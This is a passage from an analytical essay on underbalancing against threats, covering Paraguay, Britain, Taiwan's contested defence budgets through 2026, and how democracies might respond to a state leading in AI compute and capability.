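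The United States acted quickly in 1947. *Bandwagoning for Profit* quotes Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, warning the cabinet that if Greece fell into the Soviet orbit, Turkey, Italy, France and all of western Europe would feel the effects. President Truman asked Congress for aid to Greece and Turkey that March, and Congress approved it within about ten weeks, although the opposition controlled both houses.

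Democracies seem to arm less than autocracies in normal times. Templeman, Uzonyi and Flores (2015), in *Threats, Alliances, and Electorates*, treat their lower military spending as well established. But a state that usually spends little can still respond quickly to a threat. A democracy that doubles its defence spending from 2 to 4 per cent of national income when a neighbour arms has responded more than an autocracy that spends 6 per cent throughout, though the democracy may still have the smaller army.

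### Paraguay and the dangers of cohesion

Paraguay is Schweller's clearest example of a cohesive state facing divided neighbours. It probably had fewer than half a million people in 1864, against about nine million in Brazil and under two million in Argentina. José Gaspar Rodríguez de Francia, its dictator until 1840, had broken the power of the old colonial elite and the Church, and the state owned most of the land. His successors, Carlos Antonio López and his son Francisco Solano López, faced no organised opposition. They built an arsenal, an ironworks, a railway and an army larger than Brazil's regular force of about 18,000 men. In Brazil, local landowners controlled much of the National Guard and resisted sending it outside their provinces.

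Unity helped Paraguay strike first. In August 1864 López warned Brazil, which was backing one side in Uruguay's civil war, not to occupy the country. Brazil invaded anyway, and in December Paraguayan troops overran much of Mato Grosso, a weakly defended Brazilian province. López then asked Argentina to let his army cross its territory, and when Argentina refused, he attacked it too.

The invasions failed within a year, but the allies needed more than four years to finish the war, partly because of internal division. A revolt broke out in western Argentina in late 1866, and President Bartolomé Mitre, who also commanded the allied armies, had to send troops home and then follow them. Brazil, short of willing recruits, bought the freedom of slaves so that they could fight. Brazilian soldiers killed López in March 1870. By then Paraguay had lost a large part of its population, more than half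 by some estimates, although historians dispute the figures.

The Paraguayan War supports the claim that divided states mobilise slowly, though Brazil and Argentina may have been unprepared because they did not expect a country as small as Paraguay to attack them both. Paraguay's president, Francisco Solano López, said he was defending the balance of power among the River Plate states against Brazil. If he meant it, he was balancing, though recklessly, and his neighbours failed to anticipate a war that their own intervention in Uruguay had helped to cause.

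López's unchallenged power also meant that nobody in Asunción could safely warn him that he was about to ruin the country. A more general objection to treating cohesion as an advantage is that a cohesive state can expand recklessly, as Paraguay did, while Britain and the United States have balanced fairly well over the long run despite their domestic quarrels.

Britain before 1914 was politically divided but kept up its defences. In 1909 the government agreed to build eight new battleships in a single year to stay ahead of Germany. The budget that would help pay for them and for old-age pensions set off one of the worst constitutional crises in modern British history. The House of Lords rejected it, and the country held two general elections in 1910. Britain still kept its naval lead. The parties disagreed bitterly over who should pay, but few politicians in either main party would have let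 the German navy overtake Britain's.

Schweller can fairly answer that his theory concerns how much effort a state makes against a danger, and that cohesive states do make large efforts. But then cohesion measures only what a government can get its country to do. Whether that makes the country safer depends on the government's judgment, which open disagreement may improve. A good record over the long run does not contradict Kaufman either. Britain was late against Germany in the 1930s and was still on the winning side because the Channel gave it time to recover. France was also late but lacked that protection.

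### Do threats reduce American partisanship?

If political division slows a state's response to threats, it matters whether threats reduce that division. American commentators often say that the Cold War kept the parties together and that the Soviet collapse let them drift apart. The timing fits, but over the same period Southern states also moved towards the Republicans, Congress adopted rules that strengthened party discipline, and the news media became more partisan. *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, a 2021 paper by the political scientist Rachel Myrick, tested the idea with evidence that did not depend on comparing whole eras.

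She distinguished two ways a threat might unite people. It might give politicians of both parties information about how serious the problem is, so that the opposition defers to the president. Or it might change voters' sense of identity, so that they think of themselves more as Americans and less as Democrats or Republicans.

To test the effect of information, Myrick used speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2017, because votes were too rare to be useful. Between 2000 and 2015 the United States had four nuclear crises with North Korea. In that time Congress held only eighteen recorded votes on the country, but its members gave 4,468 speeches that mentioned it. Myrick identified seventy-one security crises that thirty countries had triggered for the United States. She then trained a computer program to guess a speaker's party from the words used about each country in each two-year Congress. The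 program's accuracy ranges from 50 per cent (the same as chance) when the parties talk alike to 100 per cent when they talk completely differently.

When Myrick compared each country with itself over time, the program's accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower during a crisis. The drop disappeared when she instead allowed for general changes from one Congress to the next. Most of the unity she found came from responses in the first half of the twentieth century, and speech was more partisan during many recent crises. The results were much the same for crises that led to violence, involved the Soviet Union or seemed especially grave at the time.

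Myrick's second study tracked the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' approval of the president. Crises narrowed the gap only briefly, and elections and polarization among politicians explained far more of the changes in it. In the third study, 2,500 American adults read intelligence reports about threats from China. A warning from nonpartisan experts brought Democrats' and Republicans' views of China closer together, but adding a partisan politician's message to the same warning pushed them further apart. Neither version made people dislike the other party less.

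The speech study measures vocabulary rather than policy, and two parties can talk about Iran in different words and still vote for the same aircraft carriers. None of the recent crises threatened the United States with invasion, so the results offer little evidence of how Americans would react to a danger on the scale of Germany in 1940. They are good evidence, though, that more distant dangers do not automatically create unity. The result about politicians' messages is less certain. *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, a later experiment on the threat from China, likewise found no measurable change in hostility between the parties, but it challenged the view that such threats divide Americans further.

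Myrick's book *Polarization and International Politics* (2025) examines how polarization affects foreign policy. Scholars have long argued that because voters and legislatures hold leaders to account, democracies have more stable policies, send more believable signals to adversaries and make more reliable promises to allies. In the interview *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, Myrick (2026) explained that extreme polarization weakens these advantages. Before the 2024 election, she asked 4,000 Americans to judge a president's response to an imagined crisis. They tended to approve of a policy when their own party's candidate carried it out and to disapprove of the same policy when the other candidate did. A president who can count on such loyalty has less reason to fear voters after breaking a promise to an ally.

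If Myrick is right, polarization in the United States should harm external balancing more than internal balancing. She notes that the annual defence bill remains one of the less partisan parts of American foreign policy, since few legislators win votes by calling for military cuts. But presidents now rely more on agreements that bypass the Senate and that their successors can easily abandon. She adds that foreign policy still divides parties less in the United States than in some other democracies, such as South Korea, Israel and Taiwan.

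### Why Taiwan spent less as China spent more

Taiwan has been both a dictatorship and a democracy while facing much the same threat from China, a larger neighbour that claims its territory and has not ruled out force. Until the late 1980s the Kuomintang (KMT), the party that had lost the Chinese civil war, ruled the island under martial law. Taiwan first elected its president directly in 1996. According to Templeman and colleagues, defence spending fell from more than 6 per cent of GDP in 1980 to barely 2 per cent by 2015. Adjusted for inflation, it fell from about $13 billion in 1994 to $10 billion in 2013. China's official defence budget grew at least sevenfold in the two decades to 2015, when it was nearly fifteen times Taiwan's.

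Templeman and colleagues argue that democracy contributed to the decline in three ways. Voters wanted health insurance, pensions and infrastructure, and politicians who provided them won elections. Democracy also gave more people the power to block a budget. From 2000 to 2008 the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which favours a separate Taiwanese identity, held the presidency while a KMT-led coalition controlled the legislature, and they deadlocked over arms. Finally, politicians could leave much of Taiwan's defence to the United States, and this buck-passing became more tempting once they had to compete for votes.

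The explanation is persuasive about the direction of Taiwan's spending, but it does not account for the contrast with South Korea, which also became a democracy in the late 1980s and relied on the United States, yet kept spending on defence. Taiwan's defence budget was about three-quarters of South Korea's in 1993 and only about a third of it twenty years later. Something besides elections and American support must explain the difference. One possibility is the Taiwanese parties' disagreement over whether Taiwan should be part of China. Another is that extra spending may have seemed pointless against so large an opponent.

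Taiwan's defence spending fell from about 25 per cent of government spending in 1986 to a little over 10 per cent in 2000, before most of China's build-up. Some of that decline was surely a normal result of moving away from military dictatorship. The following years look more like underbalancing. Brookings' *Defense in a democracy* puts Taiwan's defence budget at around $10 billion a year from 1998 to 2016, while China's rose sixfold between 2000 and 2013.

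Taiwan's annual defense spending roughly doubled in the decade after Tsai Ing-wen of the DPP became president in 2016. The country was no less democratic during that time, so democracy alone cannot have kept spending at its earlier level.

### The $40 billion special budget

Special budgets pay for large purchases over several years, on top of the annual defence budget. A legislature can reject one without leaving soldiers unpaid, which makes special budgets useful for studying the effects of division. The table compares three. Its figures come from Brookings, except for the last outcome, which comes from news reports discussed below.

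| Year and president | Sum sought | Control of the legislature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, Chen Shui-bian (DPP) | Almost $10 billion | Opposition | Chen dropped it after three years and moved part of it to the annual budget |
| 2021, Tsai Ing-wen (DPP) | $8.6 billion | DPP | The legislature passed it |
| 2025, Lai Ching-te (DPP) | $40 billion | Opposition | The legislature passed about $25 billion after 162 days |

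In late November 2025 President Lai proposed spending NT$1.25 trillion, about US$40 billion, by 2033 to buy American weapons, expand Taiwan's arms industry and build an air-defence network called T-Dome. He also wanted defence spending to reach 5 per cent of GDP by 2030. He was responding to pressure from Washington as well as to China, since President Donald Trump had suggested that Taiwan spend 10 per cent.

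The KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party controlled the legislature. On 30 December they used a ten-to-eight committee vote to keep the bill off the agenda for the fifth time that month (Focus Taiwan 2025). Lai had spent a year warning that time to prepare for a possible war was running out (Michigan Public 2026). In March the KMT offered a rival bill worth NT$380 billion, limited to American equipment. Brookings quotes no public KMT argument for the rival bill, but a legislator had told its author that several items in Lai's plan were too vague to identify the weapons involved.

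On 8 May 2026 Taiwan's legislature passed an opposition defence spending bill by 59 votes to none, with 48 DPP members abstaining. Lin (2026), in *Analysts see passage of scaled-down defense bill as 'positive first step'*, gives the spending ceiling as NT$780 billion, or US$24.9 billion, while Nishanth P and Sankar, in *Taiwan passes scaled-back defence spending bill*, give US$24.8 billion. Both round to the widely reported $25 billion. Of this, NT$300 billion was for weapons that Washington had approved in December and NT$480 billion was for a package it had yet to announce. The legislature must still approve each purchase before the government can spend the money.

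According to Chen, Kremer and Ocon (2026) in *Weekly Security Review*, the vote ended 162 days of deadlock. That is a fairly short delay for an eight-year programme, and the choice of what to cut may matter more. The bill removed all the money for Taiwanese industry, including funds for drones and the Chiang Kung anti-ballistic missile, the planned backbone of T-Dome. Breaking Defense's *Taiwan's parliament passes pared-back supplementary defense budget* (2026) reports that the opposition said this would guard against corruption, while the DPP accused the opposition of helping China. Su Tzu-yun, a researcher at a government-funded defence institute, told Lin that unstable funding could hold back local manufacturers, as it had during the development of Taiwan's own fighter jet.

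Taiwan's legislature passed the 2026 annual budget on 14 August, after a record delay of 266 days (Focus Taiwan, *Legislature passes 2026 budget after record delay, drone budget intact*, 2026). Even so, lawmakers cut less than 2 per cent of it and left NT$63.4 billion for drones untouched (The Straits Times, *Taiwan passes annual budget after long delay, including drone spending*, 2026). Two weeks later they rejected the cabinet's bill for buying Taiwanese drones and passed their own. *Taiwan drone bill dispute leaves NT$240 billion procurement plan in limbo* (Chuang, 2026) described the six-year programme as uncertain. In September the cabinet asked again for NT$145.7 billion of the drone and air-defence spending that the opposition had refused (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary budget*, 2026).

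### Is Taiwan underbalancing?

Taiwan's high defence spending is an argument against the view that it is underbalancing. Domino Theory's *Taiwan's Legislature Passes Reduced Special Defense Budget* notes that even the reduced special budget is the largest in the country's history. The cabinet's 2027 proposal sets aside US$35.3 billion for defence, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet approves 2027 budget proposal, defense spending at 3.01% of GDP* (2026). That is about $1,500 for each of Taiwan's 23 million people, and the island would probably not spend so much without the threat from China. As a share of GDP, the proposed spending is below the 3.3 per cent Lai had planned for 2026, mainly because the economy has grown so fast. The government forecast growth of about 11 per cent for 2026, and the planned defence budget is still 16 per cent larger than the year before.

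Spending per head shows that the threat has an effect, but it is a poor test of whether the effect is large enough. In 2013, near the low point, Taiwan spent about $440 per person on defence, roughly four times China's official budget per person two years later but less than South Korea's figure of about $650. A small state facing a much larger one has to spend more per head just to keep a deterrent. Lai's proposal is also an unreliable standard, since a president who expects cuts may ask for too much, and some of the opposition's questions about vague items were reasonable. Taiwan therefore probably fell short of what a united government would have spent by less than the NT$470 billion that the legislature removed.

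The main parties also disagree about whether China is "unappeasable", as Schweller's definition of underbalancing requires. The KMT favours closer ties and thinks engagement can lower the danger. Beijing's stated aim is unification, which most Taiwanese do not want, so concessions would have to be very large to satisfy it. But smaller concessions might postpone a conflict for a long time, and a KMT politician could defend a smaller arms budget on that ground without being naive.

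On Schweller's four variables, Taiwan in 2026 looks roughly like this.

| Variable | Evidence | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Elite consensus | The parties agree on buying American weapons but not on the danger from China, the total or the domestic arms industry | Fairly low |
| Elite cohesion | The parties clash over budgets and laws of all kinds, and the arms dispute also split the KMT | Low |
| Social cohesion | Polls show majority support for defence spending and conscription, but voters divide over Taiwan's relationship with China | Medium |
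| Government vulnerability | Lai's term runs until 2028, though the legislature can vote out the premier | Fairly low |

The codings are debatable, partly because the polls on defence measure opinion about the threat more than trust between social groups, which was the weakness in Sok's study of the Philippines. The divisions among politicians are easier to establish. An AFP report carried by SpaceWar described the KMT as deeply divided after months of fighting over the budget, with some members criticising their own chairperson.

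Taiwan scores low on the two elite variables, so Schweller would expect a weak or inefficient response. Its response fits that prediction, since it was late, smaller than the president wanted and tilted away from domestic production. Government vulnerability explains much less. The opposition could block Lai's budget without threatening his job, and in December 2025 the premier invited lawmakers to try a vote of no confidence in a separate dispute over local spending. The government's lack of a majority held it back, which fits better with the "veto players" of Templeman and colleagues than with any of Schweller's four variables.

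Taiwan's three special defense budgets also suggest that presidents without a legislative majority have more trouble funding defense. Such presidents met long resistance in 2004 and 2025, while Tsai had a majority in 2021 and got the money. The comparison is not conclusive, because Tsai asked for less and spent it on weapons made in Taiwan. But China was stronger in 2025 than in 2021, so a theory based on threat alone would predict that Lai's budget would pass more easily than Tsai's.

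The threat from China has not ended the division between Taiwan's parties. They disagree partly about the threat itself, since voters' views of China also reflect trade, family ties and whether they feel Chinese. Voters have not clearly punished either side. The DPP won 10 of 22 cities and counties in the local elections of 28 November 2026, up from five in 2022, and the KMT won 11. But Wu (2026) reported in *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections* that the campaign was mostly about welfare and other local matters, even though Chinese warplanes flew about 33 sorties towards the island around polling day.

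The parties did move closer on the amount, with the KMT raising its offer from NT$380 billion to NT$780 billion between March and May. Chinese pressure was not new by then, but some of the American offers were about to expire, and in April Washington's representative in Taipei had publicly called the budget vital. The opposition seems to have been responding to the United States, which it hopes will defend Taiwan, at least as much as to the threat from China.

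## What it would mean to underbalance against an AI leader

An AI leader here means a state whose AI systems and computing power are clearly ahead of everyone else's. Taiwan's parties disagree about China, which claims their island. Most other democracies face no such threat from today's AI leader, the United States, which is allied with many of them and sells them its models. If China took the lead instead, the United States would have to decide how to respond. In both cases, a weak response would be underbalancing only if it met Schweller's conditions: the leader is dangerous, concessions cannot satisfy it, and the responding state's effort matters.

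An AI lead matters to other states largely because of what it might become. Developers are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as people, and some hope to go on to build superintelligence, which would do it far better. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that some writers expect the first state with superintelligence could dominate the rest. Others think that spying would soon erase such a lead, or that nuclear weapons would still deter the leader.

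### The gap in computing power

Training and running the best models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so computing power is a rough measure of a state's strength in AI. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the capacity of Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They put its computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a range of roughly 3 to 12 per cent. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed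 Horinger.

Comparing single sites leaves out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Russian trade site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts it at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about twelve times Horinger's capacity, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. But chip production also shows a large American lead. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

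### Ways to balance in AI

A state can try to offset an AI leader in several ways.

| Measure | Type | What the state does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Internal balancing | Pays for or attracts data centres, chips and power stations | Building takes years, and American firms design most of the best chips |
| Models | Internal balancing | Supports companies or laboratories that train their own | A model can be out of date within months |
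| Talent | Internal balancing | Trains researchers and recruits them from abroad | They can leave for better pay |
| Pooled projects | External balancing | Shares the cost of a data centre or model with other states | Partners must agree on who controls it |
| Access agreements | External balancing, if the supplier is not the leader | Secures chips or models by treaty or contract | The supplier can withdraw |
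| Chip controls | Denial | Withholds chips, or the machines that make them | They work only for states that control part of the supply chain |

Chip controls offset a rival's power by weakening the rival, even though they don't make the balancing state any stronger. Their effects can be large. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

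An access agreement with the leader is not balancing. If Canada secured guaranteed use of American data centres, it would have better AI, but it would depend more on the United States and do nothing to offset American power.

### Other democracies and the American lead

Most democracies do not see the United States as a dangerous aggressor, just as Britain did not around 1900. The more likely danger is that Washington would use their dependence on American AI against them. Anton Leicht's *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes three strategies a great power might follow. It could treat its best AI as a weapon and share it only with trusted partners, sell it widely like oil, or offer access in return for political alignment. The Biden administration's chip export rules let only a small group of countries import large numbers of advanced chips,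 but those rules have since been withdrawn, which shows that an ally's access can depend on who is president.

Allies can probably satisfy the United States for now with moderate concessions, such as buying American technology and stopping chips from reaching China. But an American president cannot bind a successor, so allies still face the commitment problem that Savic and Shirkey describe.

Few of these countries could change the balance alone. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines AI middle powers as places that host no frontier developer but still have some influence over how others use AI. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train general-purpose models, but both fall below the frontier in estimated computing power. A group of middle powers would have more leverage. The Dutch company ASML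 is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory used with them. Together, these three countries could slow any AI leader, including the United States. But South Korea and the Netherlands rely on American military protection, and Taiwan hopes for it, so a coalition to deny the United States chips is hardly plausible today.

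By Schweller's definition, other democracies are not underbalancing against the United States, because it is not a dangerous and unappeasable aggressor towards them. They may still be under-insured. Suppose a middle power applies the earlier test, *c* < *p* × *L*, and puts the probability of a real threat, *p*, at 0.05. A national programme to match the American laboratories, at a cost *c* of 10, would be worthwhile only if the loss *L* were above 200. A reserve of computing power and the ability to switch suppliers, with a *c* of 2, would be worthwhile if *L* were above 40. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a country could sensibly reject the first policy and still be careless to neglect the second. The case for insurance also grows as hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on foreign models, because losing access would do more damage.

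Waiting for clear evidence of danger is also risky. If AI advances quickly, other states might realise that the leader is dangerous only shortly before it reaches Fiammenghi's last stage, when no coalition can stop it.

### The United States and a future Chinese lead

Failing to counter a Chinese lead would fit the definition of underbalancing better. China is a military rival of the United States, and it claims Taiwan. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) contains conflicting views on how much danger an AI lead would add. It is a set of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. In one essay, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would neither allow a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power nor provide a perfect defence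 against its missiles. The attacker could not test such a plan under realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep critical systems off networks.

If Fearon is right, even a large Chinese lead would not let China safely invade the United States. Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines have no nuclear weapons of their own, so the danger to them could be much greater. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe. A government might therefore still attack first if it wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces.

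Whether the United States could accommodate China is even less certain. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not obviously speak or act, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They think American technology companies have helped promote the idea of a race, partly out of self-interest. However, in 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan does not show what the Chinese government wants, though American competition in AI also comes largely from companies.

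Even if China's aims were limited, it would struggle to prove it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND and Perry World House collection, point out that military and civilian AI are often identical in practice. Inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets to verify a promise not to misuse AI. American promises would therefore be as hard to trust as Chinese ones.

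American effort would matter because no other state has comparable computing power and the United States could not pass the buck. The United States might also underbalance before China took the lead, by giving away advantages that would have kept China behind. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much as Huawei of the usable high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI chips in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, far fewer than Colossus 2 has now.

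China's main advantage is electricity, and Yew and Wen (2026) think it could help China narrow the gap with the United States (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*). But electricity is of limited use without enough good chips, so China would probably need American help to take the lead in hardware before 2030. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has already allowed some H200 sales to China, which they take as a sign that the United States is not consistently racing. Whether those sales are underbalancing or sensible engagement depends on China's aims, just as the answer to the same question about Britain's 1935 naval agreement with Germany depended on Hitler's.

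### How far AI moves in 24 months

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time. They define length as how long the task takes a skilled person. On their mostly software tasks, it doubles about every 3.6 months. If that held, the growth over a delay of *t* months would be

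growth = 2^(*t* / 3.6).

If a government needs 24 months to agree on a policy, find the money and build a data centre, the length of tasks the leader's models can handle could double 6.7 times in that period. They could then handle tasks about a hundred times as long. The best public models in November 2026 reached about 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. A hundred times that is 2,700 hours, or about sixteen months of full-time work.

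The table compares this rate with the seven-month doubling time that METR first estimated for 2019 to 2025.

| Delay | Growth if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3 times |
| 24 months | 100 times | 11 times |
| 60 months | 100,000 times | 380 times |

The last row covers about as long a period as the rearmament programme Britain adopted for 1936 to 1940. British ministers also faced a fast-moving rival, but German military spending only about doubled as a share of national product between 1934 and 1936. A British plan that came two years late was dangerous, but it still addressed much the same problem. A five-year AI plan might be obsolete before its first data centre opened. The figure of 100,000 is not a forecast, however, since it would mean that AI could do tasks that take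 a person more than a thousand years.

The calculation measures the leader's progress, not its lead over others. A follower improves too, and can buy or copy some of what the leader has learned. If the follower stays six months behind, the leader's models handle tasks about three times as long as the follower's, however far both advance. At the seven-month rate, the same lag would mean tasks less than twice as long. So when progress is faster, each month of delay leaves the follower further behind in capability.

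The doubling time seems fairly solid for METR's tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent change in either direction would put growth over 24 months at between about 67 and 170 times. The task lengths are less certain. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It also found the trend somewhat sensitive to which tasks it included.

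A task a hundred times as long is not necessarily a hundred times as hard or as useful, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so models could pass through that range easily. Some of the early growth in task length therefore overstated progress. This is less of a problem for the recent trend, because difficulty rises more steadily for longer tasks and the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025.

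Models also do much worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

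Progress could also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at one leading company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check these findings well. A government would be unwise to plan on exactly a hundredfold rise, or to assume that the leader will look much the same in two years.

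### Subordination, reliance or restraint

People who want a fast response fear that a state without advanced AI would have to accept the leader's terms. In an influential 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to stay well ahead of China. He argued that a comfortable lead would let Washington slow down at the critical moment to make superintelligence safe, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would not attack to prevent an American breakthrough and that Washington would use its lead to improve safety. They add that an American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home.

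For middle powers, the main alternative to matching the leader is to rely on it. Schwab and colleagues summarise Leicht's more recent argument that the drive for AI sovereignty, meaning control over one's own AI, is a miscalibrated reflex that leaves these states on a "permanent periphery". On their account, he thinks middle powers can achieve more by governing how people use AI than by trying to constrain its developers. His earlier AI Frontiers article advised that if the great powers restrict their best systems, middle powers should make themselves indispensable to one of them by supplying something it needs, and trustworthy by guarding its technology well.

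This is reasonable advice if the leader stays friendly, and following it costs far less than building rival laboratories. But becoming indispensable also takes investment, so a country that only buys subscriptions to American models has not followed the advice. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India hedge instead, delaying commitments and aligning with different powers on different issues, partly because nobody knows which technology or rules will prevail. Hedging keeps their options open as long as both great powers are willing to deal with a country that has not chosen between them. If either began to restrict its best AI to close partners, a country that hedged could end up without the best AI from either.

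Another objection to a fast response is that racing could be worse than losing. In their essays for the RAND and Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and the political scientist Sarah Kreps disagree about speed. Brundage argues that competition already leads developers to neglect safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how close their rivals are to AGI and so misjudge them. A faster and more open race might shorten that period. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage secrecy. If they are right, racing would increase the dangers Brundage describes without helping states judge how close their rivals are.

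*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to examine when a state would gain from a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. The paper sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent, based on expert surveys, and a catastrophe ruins both states. A safe win is worth 1, and *C* is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale.

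A simplified version shows how the model works. Suppose the states are equally capable, a state that races always beats one that pauses, and the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause can expect

0.85 − 0.15 × *C*.

Pausing is then better if *C* is above about 2.3, meaning catastrophe is more than 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. But if the other state is already racing, pausing gives up the chance of winning and leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged, so racing is better whatever *C* is. Two states that both dread catastrophe might therefore pause together or race together, depending on whether they trust each other.

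How bad it is to lose also matters. If the loser still gets 0.3 because the winner shares some benefits, a mutual pause becomes worthwhile once *C* is above about 1.3. Restraint is therefore easier when others believe they can live with the leader, which links the model to Schweller's question of whether an aggressor can be appeased.

In the full model, a pausing state can still win if it is far enough ahead, so a leader that sufficiently fears catastrophe may pause even while its rival races. The pressure to race is greatest when the two are nearly level. In AI, a follower that nearly catches up could therefore make both sides less willing to slow down. This conflicts with balance-of-power theory, in which a follower becomes safer by catching up. Roussel and colleagues think losing control is coming to be seen as more harmful, and cite polls in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted developers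 to prove superintelligence safe before building it. But the model depends on how much governments fear catastrophe compared with defeat, which such polls do not measure.

The possible harm from racing can be added to the earlier arithmetic. Let *q* be the extra probability of war or loss of control that a faster response creates, and *D* the damage that would follow. Racing makes sense only if

*c* + *q* × *D* < *p* × *L*.

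In the earlier example of a government that arms, *c* was 10 and *p* × *L* was 20, so the government would race if it ignored *q*. If *q* is 0.02 and *D* is 1,000, the left side rises to 30, which exceeds *p* × *L*, so the government should not race. Aschenbrenner disagrees with Rendall's group largely about the values of *q* and *D*, and no one can yet measure either.

Some forms of balancing add less to *q* than others. A state can protect its networks, prepare for biological attacks and build enough computing power to run essential services without trying to train the world's most capable model. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. A middle power would have a stronger claim to join if it had chips, expertise or a large market to offer, so some balancing could help it secure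 restraint.

A slow response is therefore underbalancing only if a united government with the same information would have done more. A government's other policies should show whether its restraint was deliberate. A government that held back because it feared a race would still fund safety research and defences and seek verifiable agreements. One that held back because its parties could not agree, or because no minister wanted to ask for the money, would probably do little of either.

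## Domestic conditions that would slow a democracy's response to an AI leader

American and European politics in 2025 and 2026 offer early evidence about which domestic obstacles would delay a democracy's response to an AI leader. The evidence is indirect, because the United States is the leader and no democracy yet faces a hostile state with better AI. An effect counts as observed if a domestic condition has already changed, delayed or blocked a decision on chips, computing power or defence. It counts as inferred if the condition exists but its effect on a future response is a guess based on theory or on the 1930s. Most of the American evidence is about keeping China behind, while the European evidence is about catching up with the United States, which most Europeans do not regard as an aggressor.

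### Elite consensus

Elite consensus requires leaders to agree on both the problem and its remedy. American leaders worry that AI might do great harm by itself and that China might gain a military advantage from it. The remedies for these two problems conflict, since slowing AI down could help China catch up, while speeding it up could make it more dangerous. Leaders who rank the two problems differently will tend to block each other's plans.

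President Donald Trump's statements about AI in the autumn of 2026 were compatible with one another, but an official could not tell from them which danger to prepare for or how much to spend. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

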